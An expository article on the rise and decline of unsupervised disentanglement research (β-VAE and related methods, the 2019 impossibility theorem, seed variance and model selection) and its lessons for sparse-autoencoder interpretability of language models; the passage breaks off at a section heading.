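# The decline of disentanglement research after 2019 and its lessons for sparse dictionary interpretability

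## What disentanglement research promised and how its methods worked

Disentanglement research is a branch of machine learning that tries to train neural networks whose internal variables each track one property of the data. Researchers call these properties, such as an object's position or colour, factors of variation. Together, the factors determine an observation. An encoding is disentangled when a change in one factor changes only one coordinate of the encoding (or one separate group of coordinates). The field grew fast between 2016 and 2018, mostly using pictures of simple objects and faces. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that no method can reach this goal from unlabelled data without further assumptions, and found no reliable gain from the methods then in use. Many leading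 researchers moved to neighbouring problems. Their experience is relevant to the newer use of sparse autoencoders to interpret language models, which also looks for meaningful variables in unlabelled data.

The goal of disentanglement can be shown with the 737,280 small black-and-white pictures that Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) generated for *β-VAE*. Each shows a heart, an oval or a square at one of 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions, in one of 6 sizes and at one of 40 rotations. Each picture has 4,096 pixels, but five numbers determine it completely. Moving the heart one step to the right changes many pixels but only one of the five numbers. A disentangled encoder would take in the pixels and return those five numbers, in any order and on any scale, without having been trained on labels for them. An entangled encoder might keep the same information but mix it, so that one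 coordinate holds horizontal position plus size and another holds horizontal position minus size. A decoder could still redraw the picture perfectly, but neither coordinate alone would give the position or the size.

### The promises

Most of the hopes for such encodings appear in *Representation Learning*, a review of deep learning by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012). The three researchers complained that engineers spent much of their effort designing features for learning algorithms by hand. They wanted networks to find the features themselves, from large amounts of unlabelled data. If a few of the factors behind an image also explain its label, a network that starts with an encoding of those factors has less to learn from the labelled examples. By the same reasoning, work done for one task carries over to others, because different tasks depend on overlapping subsets of the same factors.

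The review also explains why it favours separating factors over the older aim of invariance. An invariant feature stays the same when details irrelevant to the current task change, such as the angle of a face when the task is to recognise the person. But the trainer often cannot know which tasks will come later. The review therefore concludes that the safest course is to separate as many factors as possible and discard as little information as practical.

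The review's evidence for the shared-factor hypothesis was weaker than its argument. It cites as support the two transfer-learning challenges held in 2011, both won by representation-learning methods. These wins show that unsupervised pre-training helped, but not that separated factors were the reason. The review itself reports that, with enough labelled data, such pre-training added little or nothing to ordinary supervised training. It also acknowledges that disentangling had no obvious training objective comparable to reducing a classifier's errors, and leaves the question open: "how do we translate that into appropriate training criteria?"

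Interpretability became prominent with Higgins and colleagues, who used the word in a narrow sense. They called an encoding interpretable if a linear classifier could read it, which does not require that a person understand it. For example, if a network encodes shape, colour and size separately, a linear classifier can recognise an apple by its shape, and it will work as well on big red apples as on the small green ones it saw in training. Higgins and colleagues also hoped for what they called zero-shot inference, in which a system handles a new combination of factors by recombining ones it has already learned.

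Fairness had less precedent than the other early promises. *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic, 2018) describes a Variational Fair Autoencoder that removes a sensitive attribute from an encoding, but the method needs labels for that attribute. Hoping that separation without labels would lead to fairness was more ambitious. By 2019 the list of expected benefits had grown. Locatello and colleagues cited earlier arguments that disentangled encodings should help with interventions and with counterfactual questions about what would have happened if one factor had been different.

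### From InfoGAN to the variational autoencoder

Several groups tried to separate factors without labels before 2016, but their methods did not scale well. Higgins and colleagues judged InfoGAN, published that year, to be the first that did. It builds on the generative adversarial network, in which one network turns random noise into images while another tries to tell those images from real ones. InfoGAN adds a reward for mutual information between a few of the noise variables and the resulting image, so these variables must have a visible and recoverable effect. But training was unstable, and the design had no principled way to get from a given image back to its code.

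Later methods mostly started from the variational autoencoder (VAE), which does have one. An ordinary autoencoder consists of an encoder that compresses an input into a short code and a decoder that reconstructs the input from the code. In a VAE, as Hoffman, Riquelme and Johnson (2017), in *The Beta VAE's Implicit Prior*, put it, a distribution over codes replaces the single code. For an image x, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each coordinate j. The training procedure then draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution and sets

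zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼε.

The decoder receives these noisy coordinates, known as latent variables, and tries to redraw the image. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the decoder gives high probability to the original image, so it rewards good reconstruction. In the second term, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for this image, and p(z) is the prior, a distribution fixed in advance, usually a standard normal with independent coordinates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The whole expression is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the image, so raising it also tends to improve the VAE as a model of the data.

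With these normal distributions, each coordinate adds ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²) to the KL term. A coordinate adds zero if its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1 for every image, but it is then pure noise and carries no information about the image. A coordinate with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 is far more informative and adds about 2.3 nats (a nat is a unit of information, roughly 1.44 bits). The KL term therefore penalizes information, so the network learns to encode it only where it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

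### Raising the price: β-VAE

β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2017, changes one number in this objective:

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. The β-VAE paper derives the formula from a constrained problem: reconstruct the data as well as possible while keeping the KL term under a limit. β is the multiplier that enforces the limit. The paper gives two connected reasons for expecting values above 1 to separate factors. A tighter limit on information should force the network towards an efficient description of the data, and if independent factors produced the data, describing them one by one is efficient. The prior also has independent coordinates, so a stronger pull towards it should favour independent latent variables.

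On the images of hearts, ovals and squares, β-VAE with β = 4 scored 99.2% on a disentanglement score that its authors had devised, against 61.6% for the plain VAE and 73.5% for InfoGAN. Horizontal position, vertical position and size were each tracked by a single coordinate, while two tracked rotation. But the reconstructions were blurrier, and factors that alter only a few pixels could drop out of the code. When β was too high, the code had too little room for all the factors and mixed them again.

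Someone therefore has to choose β. Higgins and colleagues suggested scoring candidate values on a small labelled subset or, if no labels were available, varying one coordinate at a time and looking at the resulting images. Both procedures use a person's knowledge of the right factors, although the paper describes its method as completely unsupervised.

The efficiency argument is also incomplete, because it explains why a network would compress but much less about why its coordinates should line up with position and size instead of mixtures of the two. Higgins and colleagues acknowledged that nothing guaranteed this alignment, though they found it very common in practice. The 2019 theorem is based on this lack of a guarantee. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues tried to explain the alignment in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018).

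In their account, noise makes each image's code a small cloud rather than a point, and a higher β widens the clouds so that they overlap. The decoder then sometimes reconstructs the wrong image. The error is smallest when the two images look alike, so training places similar images close together. In a test on pictures of a single blurred blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position, an ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four coordinates, and small changes in the code sometimes moved the blob a long way. A β-VAE with β = 150 used two coordinates, and the blob moved smoothly as each one changed.

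They noted that this pressure alone would not stop the coordinates from rotating into mixtures of the factors. To explain what would, they relied on some factors mattering more to the reconstruction than others. Drawing a shape a few pixels out of place harms the reconstruction more than drawing it at slightly the wrong size, so a network with limited capacity should encode position first. The encoder sets its noise level separately for each coordinate, so it can encode position more precisely than size only by putting them in different coordinates.

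To check the order in which factors are encoded as capacity grows, Burgess and colleagues gave a decoder the true factors, added adjustable noise to each, and raised the permitted information from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, only position got through. Size began to appear at about 6 nats, and the reconstructions had the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8. The experiment did not test disentangling itself, because the experimenters supplied the factors that an encoder would have to discover from pixels.

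The result shows which information is most useful to encode first. Horizontal and vertical position had equal shares throughout, so a difference in usefulness cannot explain why a network encodes them instead of the two diagonals.

### Other penalties

The same paper turned this picture into a training method, which later work calls AnnealedVAE. It replaces the fixed weight β with a target C for the amount of information in the code:

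E[log p(x|z)] − γ · |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|.

Burgess and colleagues used a large weight γ (1,000 in their experiments) to keep the KL term close to C. Training starts with C at zero and raises it slowly, to 25 nats over 100,000 steps for the simple shapes. The most valuable factor should settle into its own coordinate before there is room for the next, and by the end the code has enough capacity for sharp images. As evidence, they showed image sequences in which they varied one coordinate at a time. The separation was clear for coloured shapes, but they conceded that it was unclear what the right coordinates would be for a set of chairs.

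Two other groups located the useful part of the KL term elsewhere, and both released their papers in February 2018. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, introduced FactorVAE, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced β-TCVAE. Both consider the aggregated posterior q(z), which is the average of the encoder's distributions over the whole dataset. In the fuller version that Chen and colleagues give, the average KL term splits into three parts:

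I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

I(x; z) is the mutual information between image and code, or how much the code reveals about the image. The middle term, the total correlation, compares the joint distribution of the coordinates with the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. The remaining sum measures how much each coordinate's own distribution differs from the prior.

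β-VAE raises the price of everything in this expression. Kim and Mnih argued that charging more for mutual information harms reconstruction and may do nothing for disentangling, so FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts only an extra multiple of the total correlation. By default β-TCVAE has an equivalent objective. The methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which is expensive to compute because q(z) contains one component for every training image. FactorVAE shuffles each coordinate separately across a batch of codes, which breaks any dependence between coordinates, and trains a classifier to tell shuffled codes from real ones. The classifier's odds then give an estimate of the total correlation. β-TCVAE uses a weighted estimate from each batch, which is biased but needs no additional network.

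These papers and the one by Burgess and colleagues explain β-VAE's success in ways that are hard to reconcile. Burgess and colleagues attribute it to the limit on information, while Chen and colleagues credit the penalty on total correlation, and Kim and Mnih treat the limit on information as a side effect worth removing. Chen and colleagues had some evidence for their explanation. In their tests, removing the mutual-information penalty made no significant difference, and at high β their method kept a better disentanglement score than β-VAE. Among models trained with their method, lower total correlation also went with higher scores.

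Independence is still a poor stand-in for disentanglement. Chen and colleagues wrote that before their experiments there was "no strong evidence linking factorial representations to disentanglement". A factorial representation is one with independent coordinates. Kim and Mnih pointed out that a code of pure noise has zero total correlation but carries no information about the image. Higgins and colleagues had already observed that classical statistical methods can produce independent coordinates that match none of the real factors. In natural data the factors themselves are often correlated, so Kim and Mnih thought their definition of disentanglement suited synthetic images better than most realistic ones.

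DIP-VAE, by Kumar and colleagues, applies a simpler penalty to the aggregated posterior. It matches moments, meaning summary statistics such as variances and covariances, to those of the standard normal prior. In the notation of Tschannen and colleagues, the addition to the loss is

λ · Σ (Cov[z]ᵢⱼ)² over all i ≠ j, plus λ′ · Σ (Cov[z]ᵢᵢ − 1)².

The first sum pushes the covariance between different coordinates to zero, and the second pushes each coordinate's variance to one. DIP-VAE-I computes the covariances from the encoder's means, while DIP-VAE-II uses the noisy codes. Zero covariance is a weaker condition than independence. If z₁ is symmetric around zero and z₂ equals its square, the two have zero covariance even though z₁ determines z₂. The two versions of DIP-VAE complete the set of six methods that Locatello and colleagues later compared.

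### What researchers believed at the end of 2018

Kim and Mnih, Chen and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues each proposed a new score along with a new method. Researchers were confident in the goal. In their December 2018 survey, Tschannen and colleagues wrote that uncovering a few independent factors "should be extremely useful for a plethora of downstream tasks", meaning later tasks that use the learned encoding.

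They were much more cautious about whether anyone had uncovered them. The survey calls it unclear how disentanglement should be defined and how well the methods work without supervision, so it describes the idea behind each method without judging claims of success. It concludes that explicit or implicit supervision remained key and that every method at the time relied on strong built-in assumptions. Two of its three authors, Olivier Bachem and Mario Lucic, also worked on the 2019 study, so the survey reflects the views of the later critics better than those of the field. But Kim and Mnih, who had invented one of the methods, were also cautious, writing that robust disentanglement was not fully solved even for synthetic data with independent factors.

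### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also reconstructs its input from a code, but it limits how many entries of the code are active at once. Earlier in the disentanglement literature, Bengio and colleagues had listed sparsity among the general assumptions that could help a network disentangle factors, reasoning that only a small fraction of the possible factors matter for any one observation. Bengio (2013) explains in *Deep Learning of Representations* that an autoencoder without some such constraint can simply learn to copy its input. In work on language models, the input x is a vector of activations, the numbers that the model computes at some layer while it processes text. The encoder turns x into a vector h, usually with many more entries than x, and the decoder computes a reconstruction x̂ by adding up directions from a learned dictionary, each multiplied by its entry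 in h. A common loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σⱼ|hⱼ|, where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty that drives most entries to zero. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. The weight λ, or the limit k, trades accuracy against simplicity much as β does in a β-VAE. The codes differ in shape, since a β-VAE compresses thousands of pixels into perhaps ten coordinates, while an SAE represents activations with a large dictionary and uses only a little of it at a time. The methods are worth comparing because both rest on the hope that a general-purpose constraint on reconstruction will yield variables with a recognisable meaning, without labels to specify what those variables should be.

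## Checking the theory: what the 2019 impossibility theorem rules out

The methods described so far receive no labels, so something else has to determine which variables they learn. The theorem that Locatello and colleagues published in 2019 shows that the data alone cannot do it. Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be the factors of variation, with d at least 2, and suppose they are independent, so that their joint density is a product, p(z) = ∏ᵢ p(zᵢ). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f, from the set of possible factor values onto itself, with two properties:

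∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j and almost every u,

P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u.

The first property means that changing any one factor changes every coordinate of f(z), so each coordinate mixes all the factors. The second means that f(z) has the same distribution as z.

### The simplest case

Suppose an image depends on just two factors, horizontal position z₁ and size z₂, and that they are independent standard normal variables. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

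ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Each new coordinate is normal with mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½(Var z₂ − Var z₁) = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly normal. The new pair therefore has the same distribution as the old one. But if the object moves by 1 unit and keeps its size, ẑ₁ rises by about 0.71 and ẑ₂ falls by the same amount.

Suppose one decoder draws images from position and size, and a second takes ẑ, undoes the rotation, and then does what the first does. The two decoders produce the same images with the same probabilities. An encoder that returns position and size is disentangled with respect to the first model and entangled with respect to the second, and no number of unlabelled images is enough to determine which model made them. A bigger network would not help, and neither would a penalty on dependence between coordinates. Position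 and size have zero total correlation, as do the two coordinates of ẑ, and both pairs have the same covariance matrix, so the quantities that FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE penalise cannot distinguish them.

Normal factors can be rotated directly because their cloud of points is round. Uniform factors fill a square, and rotating a square moves its corners outside the original area. The proof therefore converts each uniform factor to a standard normal one (by the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function), rotates the normal pair, and converts each result back to a number between 0 and 1. A 45-degree rotation leaves the factor values (0.5, 0.5) unchanged. Raising the first factor to 0.84 gives normal values of about (1, 0), which rotate to (0.71, −0.71) and convert back to (0.76, 0.24). This change to one factor has moved both coordinates, and the new pairs still fill the square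 evenly.

For other continuous distributions, the proof adds one more conversion at each end. It replaces each factor with its percentile, which is uniformly distributed, before the mixing and returns to the original scale afterward. The mixing can use any rotation or reflection matrix without zero entries, so the family of maps is infinite.

### From the theorem to a verdict

The 2019 paper states important conditions on its impossibility result. The abstract of Locatello's doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), omits them and calls unsupervised disentanglement "theoretically impossible".

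One condition is that the learner sees only unlabelled images, each drawn independently. The theorem does not cover a learner that also has labels for a few images, or pairs of images known to share some factors. It also does not cover video, because the frames are not independent draws. If position changes quickly from frame to frame and size changes slowly, then ẑ₁ in one frame is correlated with ẑ₂ in the next, although position in one frame is not correlated with size in the next.

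The theorem also covers arbitrary generative models, so the ordinary decoder and the one with a built-in rotation are equally admissible. Real images come from particular processes, which may have structure that a learner can exploit, as Locatello and colleagues point out. They conclude that success requires inductive biases, meaning assumptions that favour some solutions over others that fit equally well, in both the model and the dataset. The model must favour a particular set of coordinates, and those coordinates must be the true factors in the dataset, since favouring the wrong rotation does not help.

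The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and have a density, but relaxing these assumptions does little to remove the problem. The 2019 paper only conjectures a similar result for correlated factors, though correlation hardly helps methods that push coordinates towards independence. Discrete factors, such as shape in dSprites (a dataset of hearts, ovals and squares that Higgins and colleagues generated), strictly fall outside the theorem because they have no density. But all combinations of factors in dSprites are equally likely, and any reshuffling leaves them equally likely, so the ambiguity remains.

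The theorem shows that no method can work on every dataset if it relies only on independent unlabelled samples and a good fit to them. A given method may still work on a given dataset, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely that is.

### A known obstacle

Independent component analysis (ICA) is an older field that studies how to recover independent signals from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from the recordings of several microphones. The data determine the signals when the mixing is linear and the signals are not normally distributed. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that this is no longer true when the mixing can be any smooth invertible function.

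Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*, restate the argument and call the model "seriously unidentifiable" for independent samples. For any two measurements x₁ and x₂, one can construct a function of both that is independent of x₁. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are the brightnesses of two pixels. The percentile rank of x₂ among all images with the same x₁ is uniformly distributed whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁. If independence were the only test, a single raw pixel would therefore qualify as one of the image's hidden components, which is absurd.

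Locatello and colleagues cite the 1999 paper, call their own theorem perhaps unsurprising, and present the explicit construction of completely entangled coordinates as its main novelty. So the basic obstacle had been in print for well over a decade when β-VAE appeared. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of the 2019 study, notes that ICA researchers responded by shifting to time-dependent or grouped observations. By 2016 this neighbouring field was publishing ways around the obstacle, while the best-known disentanglement methods kept to independent, unlabelled images. For someone judging a research programme, that contrast may be the most useful part of the theoretical story.

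### Why variational autoencoders sometimes succeed

VAEs nevertheless find recognisable factors more often than they would if the rotation were random, so something must bias them towards those factors. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traces this bias to the encoder's diagonal approximation of the posterior.

The idealised VAE objective has the same value for every rotation of the code. In practice, the encoder adds noise to each coordinate separately (the noise has a diagonal covariance matrix), so the noise distribution can stretch along the axes but cannot tilt. "Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)" assumes that people adopted this restriction for computational convenience, which is the "accident" in its title. Burgess and colleagues had already suspected that the restriction mattered.

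Close to the code of a given image, the decoder is approximately linear. Let cⱼ be the vector of pixel changes per unit step in coordinate j. Noise with variance σⱼ² in each coordinate then adds an expected squared error of

Σⱼ ‖cⱼ‖² σⱼ².

The KL term penalizes precision, and holding that penalty fixed amounts to holding the product of the variances fixed. The error is then smallest when each σⱼ² is inversely proportional to ‖cⱼ‖², and this minimum error grows with the product of the lengths ‖cⱼ‖. Rotating the code changes these lengths but not the volume the vectors span. For a given volume, the product of the lengths is smallest when the vectors are at right angles. Training therefore favours codes in which different coordinates change the image in perpendicular directions.

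Their worked example is a decoder that turns (x, y) into (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y). The added error is 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ², which has a minimum of about 24.5 when the product of the variances is 1. Rotating the code by 45 degrees raises this minimum to 52.4, because both coordinates then have a large effect on the output and the encoder can no longer reduce the error by encoding an unimportant one less precisely.

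The experiments directly tested whether the restriction on the noise matters. On dSprites, an ordinary β-VAE averaged 0.33 on a disentanglement score that runs from 0 to 1. A β-VAE whose noise could be correlated across latent dimensions averaged 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. This is good evidence that the restriction matters, though 0.33 is far below 1 and the reported spread was 0.15.

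Perpendicular directions in pixel space are also not the same as factors of variation. If two coordinates have perpendicular effects of equal size, so does every rotation of them, and the linear argument gives no reason to choose one rotation over another. Burgess and colleagues left this problem unresolved for horizontal and vertical position. Even where the mechanism does pick out one set of axes, it does so without reference to the factors a person had in mind.

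### The contribution of the datasets

In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested whether the benchmarks had supplied the missing match. They proved that a simplified linear VAE finds the same directions as principal component analysis (PCA), which are the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. The 2018 argument had established that the VAE's directions were perpendicular, but not that they fully aligned with PCA's. They argued that a nonlinear VAE does something similar around each image, so it recovers the factors only where they line up with the local directions of greatest variance.

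Zietlow and colleagues then altered dSprites and Shapes3D, a set of rendered three-dimensional scenes. The changes to each image were slight and left the factors intact, but they gave other directions more of the local variance. The leading VAE-based methods no longer produced disentangled codes. A non-VAE method that relies on the order of observations in time did as well as before. They designed the alterations to break the match, so the result does not show how often natural data lack it. But it does make it hard to read high benchmark scores as evidence of a general ability to find factors.

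*Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) goes further and attributes disentanglement to the data and the reconstruction loss, not to special algorithmic choices or the regularisation term. It argues that the distance between two images under the reconstruction loss happens to correlate with the difference in their factors. This explanation is probably incomplete. In the 2018 experiment, letting the noise cloud tilt cut the score by almost two thirds on the same images. In 2021, altering the images made the same methods fail, so disentanglement needed biases in both the method and the data, as the theorem implies.

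### Later attempts at a full explanation

The 2018 and 2021 analyses treat the decoder as linear around each image. In *Why do Variational Autoencoders Really Promote Disentanglement?* (ICML 2024), Bhowal, Soni and Rambhatla instead treat it as a linear map followed by a nonlinear function, and prove that training favours perpendicular columns in the linear part. Their approximation had a lower error than the linear one in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, by about 4% to 15%. They also argue that perpendicular columns promote disentanglement, which earlier work had supported only by experiment. But their argument assumes that the generative factors are closely linked to the principal axes of the data, and the altered datasets of 2021 break that link. They write that the precise alignment of the code "remains an open question".

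In a December 2024 blog post, *Disentangling Disentanglement*, Carl Allen of the École Normale Supérieure in Paris argued that independent latent variables become statistically independent components of the decoder's output if changing different variables moves the output in perpendicular directions. The April 2026 version of the underlying paper, *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024), adds that how much the decoder stretches each coordinate must depend only on that coordinate. Polar coordinates show why the second condition is needed. Changing the radius and changing the angle move a point in perpendicular directions, but the same change of angle moves it further when the radius is larger, so the two effects are not separate.

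Allen proves that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for disentanglement as the paper defines it. If the true process and the learned decoder both satisfy these conditions and produce the same distribution, the learned components match the true ones up to order and sign, provided a further condition rules out ties between directions.

Allen's result does not contradict the 2019 theorem, because it restricts the class of generative models. It also changes which factors a model is supposed to recover. Suppose position and size are independent standard normal variables, and a linear decoder stretches most along position plus size and least along position minus size. A VAE that fits these data perfectly will recover the sum and the difference. By Allen's definition it has succeeded, since the sum and the difference are independent components of the data and the original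 axes cannot be identified from the distribution of images. Someone who wanted position and size would call it a failure. The disagreement is over what counts as a factor, and more mathematics of this kind will not settle it.

The paper also suggests why success is so irregular. For a VAE with normally distributed noise, the best noise covariance Σ for an image x satisfies

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βσ²) · E[JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH],

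where d is the decoder, J and H contain its first and second derivatives, σ² is the variance of the assumed pixel noise, and the average runs over the noisy codes of that image. A diagonal Σ can be optimal only if the average on the right is diagonal. But an average can be diagonal when the individual matrices are not, the two terms can cancel, and the constraint reaches only as far as the noise does. A higher β widens the noise, which would explain why it tends to help. In Allen's own dSprites experiment, averaged over five runs, disentanglement broadly rose with β when the noise was diagonal and showed no clear trend when it was not. The equation gives a direction of pressure, with no estimate of how often a training run will end at the right coordinates.

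## Checking the methods: whether the gains exceeded chance

To find out how often a training run ends at the right coordinates, Locatello and colleagues tested six methods in the same 2019 paper as the theorem: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE. They trained each method at six regularisation strengths, set by the weight on its penalty or, for AnnealedVAE, by the final capacity C. They repeated every setting with 50 random seeds on each of seven image datasets. A seed determines the random numbers used in training, such as the network's starting weights. In total, they trained 6 × 6 × 50 × 7 = 12,600 models, which would take one graphics processor of the time about two and a half years.

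The researchers trained every model with the same convolutional network and optimiser, ten latent variables and 300,000 steps, so that any difference between methods would come from the penalties. They chose the penalty strengths in advance, partly from ranges that earlier papers had recommended, and added no others after seeing the results. They scored every model on six disentanglement metrics, all of which can be computed only when the true factors are known.

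Strengthening the penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the noisy codes, as intended. But people who use a VAE's code normally take the encoder's mean μ, without the noise, and for β-VAE and β-TCVAE the total correlation of the means went up. This didn't happen with DIP-VAE-I because it penalises the covariance of the means directly.

### Method, strength and seed

The methods' score ranges overlapped heavily. Some methods reached higher maximum scores on particular datasets and metrics, but none was consistently better. To measure how much the choice of method mattered, Locatello and colleagues tried to predict each model's score from its method, separately for every dataset and metric. On average, the method alone explained 37% of the variance, and the method and strength together explained 59%. They attribute the remaining 41% to the seed, although some of it must be noise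 in the metrics. In many cases, a good run at a bad strength scored higher than a bad run at a good one.

The methods differed by more than chance on a given dataset. Each method had 300 runs per dataset, and with samples that large, six identical methods would explain only about 0.3% of the variance by luck, compared with the observed 37%. But the differences did not produce a consistent ranking, and they were no larger than the effect of the seed. In standard deviations, the spread between methods was about 0.61 of the total spread, and the spread between seeds was about 0.64.

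The average also hides a lot of variation. On SmallNORB (photographs of toys) and Scream-dSprites (dSprites shapes on patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*), the method explained about 64% of the variance, averaged over the metrics. On the other five datasets, it explained about 26%, and method and strength together explained about 50%. The lowest figure was for one metric on a dataset of rendered cars, where method and strength together explained 4%, so the scores depended almost entirely on the seed. A high percentage doesn't necessarily mean that any method did well, because one bad method can also separate the averages. AnnealedVAE, for example, performed poorly on Scream-dSprites.

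### Picking a good run without labels

If people could recognise the good runs, they could deal with seed variance by training more models. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in ten is well disentangled. A batch of 50 runs will then contain at least one good run 99.5% of the time, but a run picked at random from the batch will be good only 10% of the time. Someone with labels can score all 50 and keep the best. But the methods are meant for people without labels, who have no way to tell which of the 50 encoders to use. Selection is therefore the main practical problem. A paper that reports a high score for some setting and seed shows that a good model exists, but as Locatello and colleagues put it, this "does not guide the practitioner in finding it".

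No rule of thumb for choosing a good regularization strength worked across datasets. The quantities available during training (the reconstruction error, the KL term, the lower bound and the total correlation) had no clear relation to the disentanglement scores, as one would expect from the theorem. Good settings carried over from dSprites to a coloured version of dSprites, but not reliably to less similar datasets.

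Locatello and colleagues then tested how much a person would gain by reusing settings chosen on a labelled dataset. They drew a seed, a metric and a dataset at random and found the setting with the highest score among the models trained with that seed. They compared a model with this setting and a different seed against a model drawn at random, and repeated this 10,000 times. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model with the chosen setting scored at least as high as the random one. They repeated the test for the longer 2020 version of the study, which added an eighth dataset and brought the total to more than 14,000 models.

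| Where they tried the chosen setting | 2019 study | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric, same dataset | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Different metric, same dataset | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Same metric, different dataset | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different metric, different dataset | 54.9% | 52.7% |

Because ties count as wins, choosing by coin toss would score 50% or slightly more. The top row requires labels for the dataset in question, and even there a random model won almost one time in five. The third row is closer to the situation of someone with a new, unlabelled dataset, and the advantage there is small. The same group concluded in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a short paper for practitioners, that transferring settings does not reliably beat picking a model at random.

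A few labels can be enough to identify good models. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained 23,040 models on four datasets and tried to pick the good ones with 100 or 1,000 labelled images. They relied mainly on two metrics that run from 0 to 1. The Mutual Information Gap (MIG) compares the two coordinates that carry the most information about each factor, and DCI Disentanglement (DCI) measures whether each coordinate helps to predict only one factor. With 100 labels, 0.01% of dSprites, both metrics ranked models much as the standard metrics did on 10,000 test images. Selection still worked when each label had a 10% chance of being random, and when the labels distinguished only five values per factor. It worked less well, but was still useful, when only two of the factors were labelled.

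So good runs exist, and a little information about the desired factors is enough to find those runs. This is an easy solution for pictures of simple shapes, but it doesn't help when nobody can list the factors beforehand, which is when unsupervised discovery would be most valuable.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

Fifty seeds per setting is expensive. A calculation with invented numbers shows what a smaller experiment can detect. Suppose method A averages 0.60 on some metric, method B averages 0.64, and the scores of each vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.08. With n seeds per method, the standard error of the difference is

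0.08 × √(2/n).

For n = 5 this is about 0.051, so the gap of 0.04 is only 0.8 standard errors, and the usual 5% significance test requires about 2. An experiment of this size would detect the difference about one time in eight. About one time in five, the worse method would come out ahead. To detect the difference 80% of the time, each method needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08/0.04)² ≈ 63 seeds.

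Here 1.96 is the threshold for the 5% test and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives 80% power. Even the 50 seeds of the 2019 study would be slightly too few. The same arithmetic applies to any method whose results depend on the seed, including sparse autoencoders.

Real spreads can be smaller or larger than 0.08. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports DCI scores for β-VAE on dSprites that ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.129. For FactorVAE on Shapes3D, the standard deviation was 0.031. Detecting a gap of 0.04 would take about 160 seeds per method with the larger standard deviation and about 10 with the smaller, so the number of seeds needed depends on the comparison. Some gaps are too small to detect with any realistic number of seeds. *Disentangled Representation Learning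 via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) lists average DCI scores on Shapes3D of 0.611 for FactorVAE and 0.613 for β-TCVAE, with spreads of 0.082 and 0.114.

Reporting only the best run makes the problem worse. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The inferior method A would therefore have a best-of-ten score of about 0.72 on average, well above the true average of method B. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) still describes training every model with ten seeds and reporting, for each family of methods, only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error. The paper calls this "a best-case rather than an expected-case protocol" and treats it as a limitation. Low reconstruction error is also a poor guide to disentanglement, so the chosen run may not be the most disentangled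 one.

### Limits of the 2019 study

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the six preset strengths may have missed the best value for some methods. Two of the 36 settings were the same model, because β = 1 turns both β-VAE and β-TCVAE into the ordinary VAE. The shared design also differed from some of the original papers. For example, β-TCVAE was trained with a batch size of 64, whereas its inventors had used 2,048, although they had found that small batches did it little harm. The study did not vary the architecture, the optimiser or the number of latent variables.

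The 37% and 59% are therefore specific to this grid of settings. A wider range of strengths would probably have raised the share due to strength, and a different architecture might have made training more stable. But arguing that a method would have done better with more tuning raises the selection problem again, because tuning requires a score and the available scores require labels.

### Ranking models by their agreement

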